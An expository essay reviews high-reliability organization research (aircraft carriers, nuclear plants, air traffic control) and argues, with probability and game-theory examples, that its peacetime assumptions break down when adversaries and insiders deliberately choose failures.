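# Why Reliability Practices from Peacetime Operations Break Down under Active Adversaries

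## High-reliability organizations and the conditions they depend on

A high-reliability organization is one that runs a hazardous, complex system for long periods with very few serious accidents. The usual examples are nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control centres. Social scientists have studied such organizations since the mid-1980s, and managers in hospitals and many other fields have tried to copy the practices the researchers observed.

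The organizations in these studies dealt with weather, worn parts, fatigue and honest mistakes. While researchers were observing them, they seldom, if ever, faced an adversary, meaning a person, group or machine that tries to make the system fail or misbehave. Whether their practices would work against an adversary depends on the assumptions behind those practices, only some of which the researchers wrote down.

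### How the idea arose

The project began at the University of California, Berkeley, with the political scientist Todd La Porte (a former Marine attack pilot), the psychologist Karlene Roberts, and the physicist Gene Rochlin. The organizational theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, which people from the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant also attended. Managers from all three organizations felt they faced the same problems.

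Over three years of carrier fieldwork, three senior researchers went to sea on two ships for five to ten days at a time. They split up on board, so one might work the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned in the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. They preferred watching to questionnaires because a questionnaire is useful only to someone who already knows roughly what to ask. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, specifies that they studied the peacetime flight operations of one carrier group. The researchers also picked organizations they already believed to be highly reliable, and never meant to draw a large sample and check which ones qualified.

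Roberts concedes that choosing organizations for their good results cannot show that their practices produced those results. The team also knew little about the organizations' histories, so it could not easily tell useful habits from obsolete ones. Roberts illustrates the risk with an apocryphal army story about a gunner who stood to one side with his fist clenched whenever the gun fired, because crews had once needed somebody to hold the horses.

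The carriers and power plants were interesting because, according to one theory, they should have failed. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents in some technologies are inevitable, or "normal". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines the two properties on which his theory rests. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. It has tight coupling when its parts are so interdependent that a change in one quickly affects the rest. In a system with both, small unrelated failures can combine into an unfamiliar problem that spreads before operators work out what it is. Extra safeguards may not prevent this, because each one adds complexity. In 1966,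 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

The Berkeley researchers Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, start from the general finding that most organizations of this kind "will fail spectacularly at some point", which they grant is supported by experience as well as theory. They were puzzled by the organizations that had not failed. Carriers did become safer over the decades. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* gives US Navy figures of 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But better equipment, such as the angled flight deck and the mirror landing system, arrived over the same decades, so the fall is weak evidence for any particular way of organizing people.

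In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan set the two positions against each other by studying near misses with nuclear weapons, events that could have become accidents but did not. Examples alone could not settle the dispute. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that a reader can take Sagan's incidents as evidence of either luck or a robust system.

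### Five practices

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld shifted attention from how these organizations are built to what their people do from moment to moment. They described five practices and called the resulting alertness collective mindfulness. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) later illustrated the five with a fire at which most of those practices lapsed. In May 2000 a crew lit a planned burn of 300 acres at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. The fire escaped, unexpected winds drove it towards Los Alamos, and it burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes.

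Preoccupation with failure means treating every lapse as a possible symptom of a system-wide problem, and rewarding people who own up to one. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all aircraft.

Reluctance to simplify means distrusting neat categories and quick diagnoses. At Bandelier, the man in charge of the burn rated its complexity on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, which someone had posted online by mistake. The correct scale was 1, 3 and 5. He followed the posted scale correctly and got a rating of low to moderate, but the correct scale would have given moderate to high. That rating would have required more people on standby and perhaps a different man in charge, because he was not qualified to direct high-complexity burns.

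Sensitivity to operations is close attention to the front line, where problems first appear. When the Bandelier crew asked for twenty fresh firefighters to help keep the fire from escaping, the dispatcher replied that fresh crews were for fires that had already escaped.

Commitment to resilience means expecting errors and building the ability to contain them and recover. That requires slack, which the Bandelier crew did not have. By the time relief came, the remaining crew members had been working for nearly thirty hours, well past the normal limit of sixteen.

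The last of the five, deference to expertise, was called "underspecification of structures" in 1999. Lichtner and Westbrook, in *Collective Mindfulness and Processes of Sensemaking*, treat both names as labels for the same practice, in which whoever knows most about a problem handles it, whatever their rank. On aircraft carriers, decisions move around the ship until they reach someone with the specific knowledge. At Bandelier, by contrast, a temporary dispatcher put off a decision at three in the morning until a supervisor came in at seven.

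The fire illustrates the practices but does not test them. Weick and Sutcliffe already knew how it had ended when they looked for lapses, and they would have found a few in most organizations under strain.

### Steady inputs, steady processes

The practices depend on conditions that La Porte and Paula Consolini described in 1991. Leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and agreement about these goals was unequivocal. People knew almost everything technical about their work, and the technical processes had become stable. They learned from incidents and near misses because trial and error risked disaster. Anyone who noticed a problem, regardless of rank, owned it until they had solved it or someone better placed took it over. The organizations also had redundancy, which means having more than one component, person or barrier able to do the same protective job. On a carrier, at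 least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the machinery that stops a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations watches over them.

Paul Schulman, a public administration scholar in the Berkeley group, summarized the strategy as a formula: low input variance plus low process variance gives low output variance, meaning predictable results. Input variance is how much the organization's resources, demands and surroundings fluctuate. Process variance is how far the work departs from procedures analysed in advance.

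Nobody calculates with this formula, but it explains much of what these organizations do. American law forbids running a nuclear plant outside the conditions that engineers have analysed. Staff start with the events that must never happen and work backwards to the conditions that could lead to them, such as too much noise in a control room, an edgy operator or a backlog of corrective reports. When they notice one of these conditions, they pull back. Schulman accepts that conditions fluctuate all the time, and the skill lies in keeping them within a band that people have studied. But the outside world also has to stay roughly within that band, and an adversary has every reason to act outside it.

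### The engineers' objection

From a systems engineering perspective, Leveson and colleagues see these conditions as the theory's weak point. They argue that ordinary safety engineering can already make a technology fairly safe if people know nearly everything about it, and that the hard cases are those where knowledge is missing. Dulac and colleagues use the Space Shuttle as a contrast. It had over 4,000 components in the most critical categories, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with potential problems unresolved.

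Leveson and colleagues argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control do not refute Perrow, because neither is tightly coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow, whose chart puts manufacturing among the safer industries although refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they failed.

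This criticism damages the original research less than it first seems to. According to Bourrier, the Berkeley group never considered NASA a high-reliability organization, so the Shuttle doesn't contradict the group's claims about its own cases. The two camps also mean different things by stability. Rochlin and colleagues called flight operations at sea the least stable environment they studied, while Leveson and colleagues reply that carrier aviation has seen only a few major changes in some 75 years. Both can be right, because wind and deck conditions change by the minute while the technology changes over decades. The objection is stronger against later work that offers the practices to everyone, such as *Managing the Unexpected*. That book describes operators with an incomplete understanding of their own systems, which is hard to reconcile with the "nearly full knowledge" that La Porte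 and Consolini reported.

A separate objection is that reliability is not safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed even though every part worked as specified. Its legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. Following its specification, the software interpreted these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. Conversely, a chemical plant that never runs is safe but unreliable, because it produces nothing.

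Reliability is defined "under given conditions", and hostility changes those conditions. A carrier in peacetime can put off flying in bad weather with few consequences. In war, Leveson and colleagues argue, safe launches and landings have to compete with speed and the aims of the wider campaign, and even the safety of the ship may not come first. This argument rests mostly on reasoning about goals. Dulac and colleagues looked for statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in combat and found none.

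### Eight assumptions

Unlike weather or wear, an adversary deliberately changes the conditions an organization takes as given, and can use probing, spoofing and manipulation. Probing is testing a system repeatedly to learn how it responds and where it is weak. Spoofing is sending false signals or data that the receiver takes for real. Manipulation is getting people or software inside a system to do the adversary's work, by deceiving them, pressing them or shaping the information they rely on.

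Engineers who must justify running a hazardous system often write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. If the evidence comes from peacetime operation, it depends on eight assumptions about that environment. Some are explicit in high-reliability theory, and the others are inferred from the practices it describes.

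1. Nobody chooses the failures. This is an inference from the cases, where the causes are wind, tiredness, missing parts and misread policies. None of these waits for the hour when a crew is weakest.

2. Safeguards fail independently. This too is an inference. La Porte and Consolini define redundancy as being able to carry out a task if the primary unit "fails or falters", which leaves open whether the backup will falter as well. Dulac and colleagues supply the missing premise: redundancy depends on components failing at random, which is what makes two failures together so much rarer than one. The premise did not hold for a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami, which lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had installed three oil plugs without their seals. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, one cause that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards together.

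3. Instruments and messages are truthful. Roberts reports that carriers used twenty different communication devices, so that word would get through in time. Weick and Sutcliffe discuss dead gauges, the wrong scale on the internet, and people who keep quiet out of fear, ignorance or indifference. In each case information is missing or mistaken. That nobody has forged it is an inference, and extra channels are little help if the same forgery arrives on all of them.

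4. The past record predicts the future. Here the authors pull in two directions. In 1990 Roberts proposed a test that relies on the record: ask how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically and did not, and if the answer is in the tens of thousands, it is highly reliable. (Dulac and colleagues object that hardly any organization would fail this test, and would rather compare accident rates.) Weick and Sutcliffe, however, praise the same organizations for being wary of their own success. The researchers trusted the record when they chose whom to study, and then admired people who did not trust it.

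5. Trouble gives warning signs. Weick and Sutcliffe say so outright: trouble starts small, with weak symptoms that are easy to miss. The search for early conditions that Schulman describes depends on this. It is a fair assumption about corrosion or an overworked crew, and a poor one about an intruder who is taking care to leave no trace.

6. Sharing knowledge of weaknesses helps safety. The authors state this as well. Members should report errors and pass on near misses, because nobody can form a picture of operations while others withhold the symptoms. They leave unstated the further condition that no hostile reader sees the reports.

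7. Everyone inside wants the system to work. La Porte and Consolini come close to stating this when they describe unequivocal agreement on goals. Dulac and colleagues doubt even that much, since employees have careers to protect and contractors have customers to keep. Mixed motives are still some way from sabotage. The absence of anyone who wants an accident is an inference, and deference to expertise leans on it heavily, because it hands decisions to whoever appears to know most.

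8. Stopping is safe and available. Schulman states this for organizations such as nuclear plants, where shutting down takes priority over output as risk rises. For carriers it is an inference from a rule that La Porte and Consolini reported, that even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain why the rule works. The seaman can decide in only one direction, towards a safe state, and there is usually little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport the same move can be dangerous: pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. A ship under attack may have no safe state to go back to, and for some adversaries a system that has stopped is the whole aim.

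## Probability and game models of failures that someone chooses

Engineers usually estimate the reliability of a protected system in three steps. They find out how often each safeguard fails, multiply the failure rates of safeguards that back one another up, and project the result into future years. The first step assumes that nobody chooses the failures (assumption 1), the second that safeguards fail independently (assumption 2), and the third that the past record predicts the future (assumption 4). Without these assumptions, the answer can change by a factor of a thousand or more.

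### Two safeguards that fail together

Suppose a plant has two protective systems, and each fails one time in 1,000 when it has to act. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together one time in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, use the same figures and warn that claims of independence are "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments with different versions of the same program, the versions' failures were strongly correlated. Running several versions was still considerably safer than running one, but much less safe than independence would imply.

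The reason is that some inputs are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for everybody. Littlewood and Strigini apply the point to a pair of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for attacks. Call a(x) the probability that detector A misses a particular attack x, and b(x) the same for detector B. If attacks arrive at random from some mix, and a and b are the average miss rates over that mix, then

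P(both miss) = a × b + cov(a(x), b(x))

The last term, the covariance, is positive when the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, zero when their misses are unrelated, and negative when each tends to catch the attacks the other misses. In some of the software experiments, it was much larger than the product before it.

In an invented example, two detectors each miss 1% of common attacks and 50% of a rare kind that makes up 2% of all attacks, and their misses are independent within each kind. Each detector then misses about 2% of attacks overall, so multiplying the two rates suggests that one attack in 2,500 gets past both. The correct figure is about one in 200, and nearly all of those attacks are of the rare kind.

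That figure still holds for attacks that arrive in fixed proportions. An attacker who learns of the weak spot will send only the rare kind, and one attempt in four will get through. The chance of a double failure is the average of a(x) × b(x) over everything that might arrive when demands are random, but it is the largest value of a(x) × b(x) when an attacker can pick x. If a single input in a million is certain to defeat both safeguards, the average is one in a million and the largest value is one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want detectors measured separately on each category of attack, because attackers control the overall mix.

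Backups still help against some threats. Littlewood and Strigini consider threats to the internet's 13 root name servers, the machines at the top of the system that turns web names into addresses. Fires and floods at different sites are close to independent, so they will practically never disable all 13. An attacker who wants to destroy the servers physically, or has to guess a separate password for each, faces nearly 13 times the work of attacking one. But a flaw that all the servers share takes barely more effort to exploit on all 13 than on one. And if an intruder can corrupt the whole set from any one server, each additional server gives the intruder another way in.

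Designers can also aim for something better than independence by making each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others, which makes the covariance in the formula negative. To do this, they need to know how each safeguard fails in more detail than most test reports provide.

### A million tries

A one-in-a-million failure is reassuring in a plant that faces ten demands a year. An attacker on a network can supply the million demands. If each try succeeds with probability q, and the tries are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability

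1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million and N is a million, this is about 63%. Three million tries raise it to 95%. At ten tries a second, the first million take less than 28 hours. Software testers use the same formula when looking for faults. In an example from the programming textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a test that fails one time in ten has a 41% chance of exposing the failure in five runs.

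Treating tries as independent assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier ones. An attacker who never repeats a try is certain to find the single bad input among a million, after about 500,000 tries on average. Probing for feedback can shorten the search much further. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but if it clicks whenever a digit is right, a thief needs at most sixty tries. An adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes method in response, looks for this kind of feedback.

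What happens after the first success matters at least as much. When a safeguard fails by accident, it fails that way again only if the same circumstances recur by chance. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone closes it. Once they have found it, each try succeeds with a probability close to one. If the owners take a week to repair the hole, an attacker making ten tries a second can get in six million times. The damage then depends far more on the speed of repair than on the original one-in-a-million figure.

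Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to deliberate attacks because the owner of a system still cannot tell when the next successful intrusion will arrive. Some security specialists reject this view because attackers know what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini are right that people who call a system "sufficiently secure" are making a judgement of probability, even if they don't write it down. But they concede that the probabilities are hard to estimate. Mass vandalism leaves plenty of data, whereas extrapolating from statistics to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible. The formula still holds for such an attack, but nobody knows what value of q to use.

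### What a clean test record can support

Testing is one way to estimate a failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction p of demands, it passes all of n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 picks n so that a system failing exactly that often would pass every test only 5% of the time. Solving 0.999^n = 0.05 and rounding up gives n = 2,995, so the tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

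Engineers in many fields use the same formula. Makers of heart valves commonly want 95% confidence that a component is 90% reliable, which takes 29 tests with no fractures, or 46 if they allow one, according to *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing* (2023). For the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, assessors used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. At 99% confidence, the formula requires about 46,000 tests without a failure, which is within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 given in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

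All these bounds apply to an average failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) defines p as the probability of failing on a demand drawn at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations or inputs that a system meets in use. Three thousand clean tests limit the average failure rate over that mix but not the failure rate on its worst input.

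Suppose one input in 100,000 always crashes the system. Three thousand random tests drawn from ordinary use will miss it 97% of the time. The system will then pass, which is the correct result for ordinary use, where it fails only once in 100,000 demands. But anyone who finds the bad input can crash the system at will. And if nobody would ever send that input by accident, tests drawn from ordinary use will never include it, no matter how many are run.

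Both 2022 papers address a different weakness, the requirement that tests be independent of one another, and find ways to keep some confidence when they are not. Testers also often have a stock of cases that do not follow the profile at all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which is about testing AI systems, offers techniques for that problem. These methods improve peacetime estimates, but to get a comparable figure for hostile use, a tester would need to know which inputs the attacker will favour, and the attacker can choose them after the tests are over.

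People rely on Assumption 4 when they extend a test result into the future. An airliner type may make between 100 million and a billion flights, but it might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how regulators can build confidence in stages. At first, they need enough confidence only for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

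This reasoning works well for design faults that ordinary flying would reveal, as long as next year's flights resemble this year's. It works less well against an adversary. The danger then grows along with the clean record, because the adversary can spend the quiet months studying the software and a larger fleet is a more attractive target.

### Guarding where the last attack came

Past attacks can mislead a defender even more directly than past successes. Suppose a defender has one unit of defence to divide between two targets, worth 100 and 50. The probability that an attack succeeds is one minus the share spent on that target, so an attack always succeeds against an unguarded target and never succeeds against one that gets the whole unit. All earlier attacks were aimed at the target worth 100.

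| Share of defence on first and second target | Expected loss if the first is attacked | Expected loss if the second is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| All, none | 0 | 50 |
| Half, half | 50 | 25 |
| Two-thirds, one-third | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A defender who trusts the record guards only the first target and expects to lose nothing. An attacker who can see the guards attacks the second target instead, and the defender loses 50. Let s be the share of defence assigned to the first target. The loss is then 100 × (1 − s) if the attacker chooses the first target and 50 × s if the attacker chooses the second. The worst-case loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when s is two-thirds. Shifting defence from there toward either target increases the loss from an attack on the other.

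US agencies long ranked such risks by multiplying threat (the chance of an attack), vulnerability (the chance that it succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). If threat is estimated from past attacks, the first target scores 1 × 1 × 100 and the second scores zero, so the first gets all the guards. The threat figures are then wrong, because they depended on where the guards were before. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) criticizes the formula for leaving out correlations of this kind. Cox prefers a two-level calculation, of which the table above is a very small example. The defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then picks the defence for which that reply does the least harm.

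Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, construct a case in which even a long and accurate record would mislead the defender. The defender knows only the first row of figures below, while the attackers know the other two rows.

| | Plan A succeeded | Plan B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
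| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with plan B as with plan A. Plan A looks four times as dangerous in the record only because the elite attackers mostly used it. If the defender strengthens the guard against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate doubles. The figures are invented, and the 91% comes from only eleven attacks. They prove that a record can mislead in this way, but not how often real records do.

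Attackers can also do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides believe that plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B a 60% chance, and a successful attack on an undefended target would kill a million people. If the attacker's research is too weak to change the choice of plan, defending only against B is the right choice. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and turns to A if it won't, defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while a thinner defence against both saves 576,000. So the best defence depends on what the attacker can learn, which the defender may have no way of knowing.

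Unlike in the toy game, the defender in the model of Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), *Choosing What to Protect*, can only guess what each target is worth to the attacker. The attacker sees the defences and strikes wherever the chance of success times the attacker's own valuation is highest. Making one target safer therefore makes an attack on the other more likely. A minor target can become "too secure", in the words of Bier's 2005 report on the model, also titled *Choosing What to Protect*, and the defender may do better to leave it unprotected. Bier adds that occasional small attacks can mean a defence is working, since it has steered attackers away from worse ones. Someone who judges the defence by counting incidents would conclude that it is failing.

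### Attackers who do not play the game

These models assume that attackers are well informed and rational. The attacker in Bier's model observes every defensive investment perfectly, and Bier notes that the model leaves out hackers who attack the most secure system because it is the most secure. In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe object that standard models assume attackers maximize their average reward, whereas some attackers, such as terrorist groups, tend to avoid risk.

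Laracy (2007) doubts the whole approach in *A Systems-Theoretic Security Model for Large Scale, Complex Systems*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised. Laracy argues that people often lack the information and rationality that game theory assigns to them, and that the payoffs in the models are largely expert guesses. Many models also treat protection as improving smoothly with spending, but moving a building somewhere safer is all or nothing, and a defence strong enough to deter attackers altogether changes the odds abruptly.

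Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, tried to estimate the losses a government would suffer from misjudging whether an attacker is strategic. They used estimates of terrorism losses for 47 American urban areas and the $675 million in federal security funding those areas received in 2004. In their model, the attacker either responds strategically to the defences or strikes according to fixed probabilities that the government knows. They compared two mistaken governments, one certain that the attacker is strategic and the other certain that the attacker is not.

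In the main runs, the government that overrated the attacker lost no more than the other government as long as the probability of a non-strategic attacker was below 73%. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, this threshold stayed above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases.

Hedging is less favourable in the toy game. If the attacker may keep returning to the first target instead of adapting, the two-thirds split gives an expected loss of 33.3 either way, while guarding only the first target gives an expected loss of 50 times the probability that the attacker adapts. Hedging is therefore better only if that probability is above two-thirds. In Shan and Zhuang's model the threshold is only about 18%, because hedging reduces losses much more there. A government that guards only New York leaves Chicago open to a loss of $115 million, while spreading the money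 limits the expected loss from an attack on any city to about $21 million.

The objection about rationality has merit, but how much depends on what a hedge costs and what it saves. A defender can estimate both without knowing how the attacker thinks. Shan and Zhuang's results rest on the generous assumption that the government and the attacker value every city alike. The results are also calculations from a model, and no one has tested them against real attacks.

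### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the American government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, who had earlier tested Perrow's theory against the Berkeley group's in a study of nuclear near misses, gave three reasons why extra guards might make the sites less secure in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004).

An added safeguard may introduce a common-mode failure. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Each new guard might likewise be an insider threat. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi kept Sikh bodyguards after ordering a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984, and two of them killed her that October. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* treats her decision to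 keep them as a classic failure.

The danger can arise without malice. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a post with the same title as Sagan's article, retells a case from *The Limits of Safety*. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that if the radar went silent the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. The bomber crashed about seven miles away. If it had hit the radar, the backup might have produced the signal of attack that it was there to check.

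Sagan's second reason is shirking, in which people take less care because they believe that others will do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that shirking played a part in the loss of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, yet it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Sagan's third reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take greater risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. Norman adds a fourth problem, that conscientious workers defeat any precaution that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket.

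Sagan modeled shirking among guards by assuming that one guard alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Each guard is then 60% effective in a force of two, 45% in a force of three, and 0% in a force of six. If guards succeed or fail independently and the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, a force of n guards with individual effectiveness e has an overall effectiveness of 1 − (1 − e)^n. This peaks at 84% with two guards. If every guard stayed 75% effective, as ordinary redundancy arithmetic assumes, six guards would reach 99.98%.

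Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse comes from subtracting 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each new guard. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force behaves quite differently.

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
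| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, the force's effectiveness eventually declines, to about 70% at fifteen guards, but never collapses. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because experienced people protect many facilities with large guard forces and evidently do not think six guards are worthless.

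Bunn also lists ways in which having more guards helps. Some guards at American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a bigger force might stand and fight. A large force can also require that nobody does a critical job alone. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, but one among twenty should make little difference. But hasty expansion brings overtime, weaker background checks and less training.

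A simulation suggests that insiders are the most serious of Sagan's three problems. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, modelled managers who keep hiring guards until they feel secure. When the guard force outgrew the managers' ability to supervise it, infiltrators got in, security fell, and the managers hired still more guards. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not reverse the gains from hiring, though it made the damage from infiltrators worse. Overcompensation alone did not make hiring backfire either, but it led managers to take on more risky facilities, which brought the system to a critical point where infiltrators could easily undermine it. When supervision grew with the force, security recovered. These results depend on numbers that Ghaffarzadegan chose, such as a drop in each guard's effectiveness to 70% once a site has a fifth more guards than it needs.

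Sagan's argument therefore shows that adding guards can backfire, but not whether it does so at any actual site. Bunn stresses that the true curve is unknown, because no public data exist on how strong these effects are. There may not even be a single curve, since a force that reliably beats three attackers may be helpless against ten. American regulators deal with this by setting a design basis threat, a written description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Bunn proposed collecting the missing data from the mock attacks already required to test guard forces against that threat.

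## What researchers of reliable organizations found about security

After September 2001, some of the people who developed high-reliability theory asked whether it also applied to terrorism and sabotage. They knew the organizations well, but relied mostly on argument and analogy. Other researchers later did fieldwork in organizations that face real adversaries, but there is little of it.

### Airports and infrastructure

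H. George Frederickson and Todd La Porte applied high reliability theory to airport screening in *Airport Security, High Reliability, and the Problem of Rationality* (2002). Screeners can err by letting an attacker through or by stopping a harmless passenger. With the same equipment and staff, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Frederickson and La Porte argued by analogy that screening needs the conditions researchers had found in places like air traffic control, such as skilled staff, backups and a habit of reporting mistakes.

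The analogy is weakest in how people learn from mistakes. If one passenger in ten million is an attacker, and a checkpoint stops 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will stop about 100,000 harmless people for every attacker it catches. Screeners therefore get a lot of practice dismissing alarms. Air traffic controllers can see on their screens when two aircraft come too close, but a screener who misses a knife usually never finds out, while a passenger who was rehearsing an attack learns that the knife got through.

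La Porte (2006), in *Challenges of Assuring High Reliability When Facing Suicidal Terrorism*, considered American infrastructure as a whole. He described the new threat as "sustained social predation", sometimes by attackers willing to die. The infrastructure is spread over a wide area, its parts depend tightly on one another, and some of it is dangerous to people nearby. Outside telecommunications, it also has fewer spare components and alternatives than it used to, because of deregulation and growing pressure to cut costs. Yet the public considers even limited outages unacceptable.

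Unlike an aircraft carrier or a nuclear plant, most infrastructure has no perimeter and no crew who know one another, and it has been losing the slack that reliable organizations use to recover from errors. La Porte's argument identifies where an attack could do the most harm, but it does not measure how well any particular utility would cope.

### Failure and vulnerability

Schulman, of the Berkeley group, compared safety and security in detail in 2020. He had heard the head of a large utility tell a conference that good safety management should take care of security too, which he considered a "convenient untruth". He based his account of safety on fieldwork, but his account of security is an argument with examples.

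Schulman distinguishes failure from vulnerability. Failures come from worn parts, mistakes and misunderstandings, and a complex system always has more ways to fail than to work. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to cause harm. Adversaries make more disasters possible because they look for and target vulnerabilities, and attackers who do not need to survive have even more options. According to Schulman, the organizations he studied may have been hardened against outside assault and were well organized against honest error, but were poorly prepared for deliberate sabotage by their own staff. They had relied on everyone inside wanting the system to work (assumption 7).

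His main example is the cockpit door. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines strengthened their cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. In March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 stepped out of the cockpit, and the co-pilot locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside. The lock worked as intended, so the captain could not get back in. The crash shows that a barrier against outsiders can give an insider more power. It does not prove that strong doors were a mistake, since nobody knows how many hijackings they have prevented.

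Schulman also doubts that early warnings (assumption 5) work as well against attackers, who conceal their preparations and may send false signals to disguise their intentions. A team that has learned to respond to every weak signal could spend its time on signals the attackers invented.

Risk assessments have a similar problem. When a safety team ranks hazards and spends the most on the worst, the hazards don't react to the ranking. But attackers who learn of a security ranking may strike the targets at the top because it identifies them as valuable, or those at the bottom because they are probably the least defended. Brown and Cox showed the same effect numerically with invented attack plans. Schulman adds that an organization can make its assessment wrong by publishing it.

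Secrecy, the obvious remedy, conflicts with how reliable organizations work. Their departments plan jobs together, investigate incidents together and revise one another's procedures, so that people understand how their own work affects the whole system. An insider who wants to do damage can learn a great deal from these discussions. Restricting the information limits what the insider learns, but it also limits what is known to an engineer who might otherwise notice that two harmless-looking jobs are dangerous in combination. Gates and guards also make it harder for staff to reach one another, and rules about information can slow cooperation with other organizations in an emergency.

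Planning and improvisation also conflict. Schulman thinks these organizations widen the range of events they expect by imagining the worst cases in advance, so he considers Weick and Sutcliffe's well-known phrase "managing the unexpected" a poor description of them. Such planning suits a settled technology, but relying heavily on prior analysis can make people rigid when an attack departs from the plan.

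For these reasons, Schulman does not expect security to reach the standard these organizations set for safety, which is to rule out certain events altogether. A utility can train, supervise and dismiss its own staff, but it has little control over the other organizations it depends on. It also cannot guard everything, and an attack on a minor target, even a failed one, may achieve its purpose by frightening people.

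### What safety habits can contribute

Schulman nevertheless favours managing safety and security together. Both require people to notice when they have misunderstood a situation, so the habit of searching for errors and questioning assumptions helps with both. He particularly emphasizes what he calls reliability professionals, experienced people who feel responsible for the whole system, not only their own jobs. He found them at every level, from control operators to chief executives. They are good at recognizing patterns, and colleagues take them seriously when they say they are uncomfortable with an action, especially if they have the authority to stop work.

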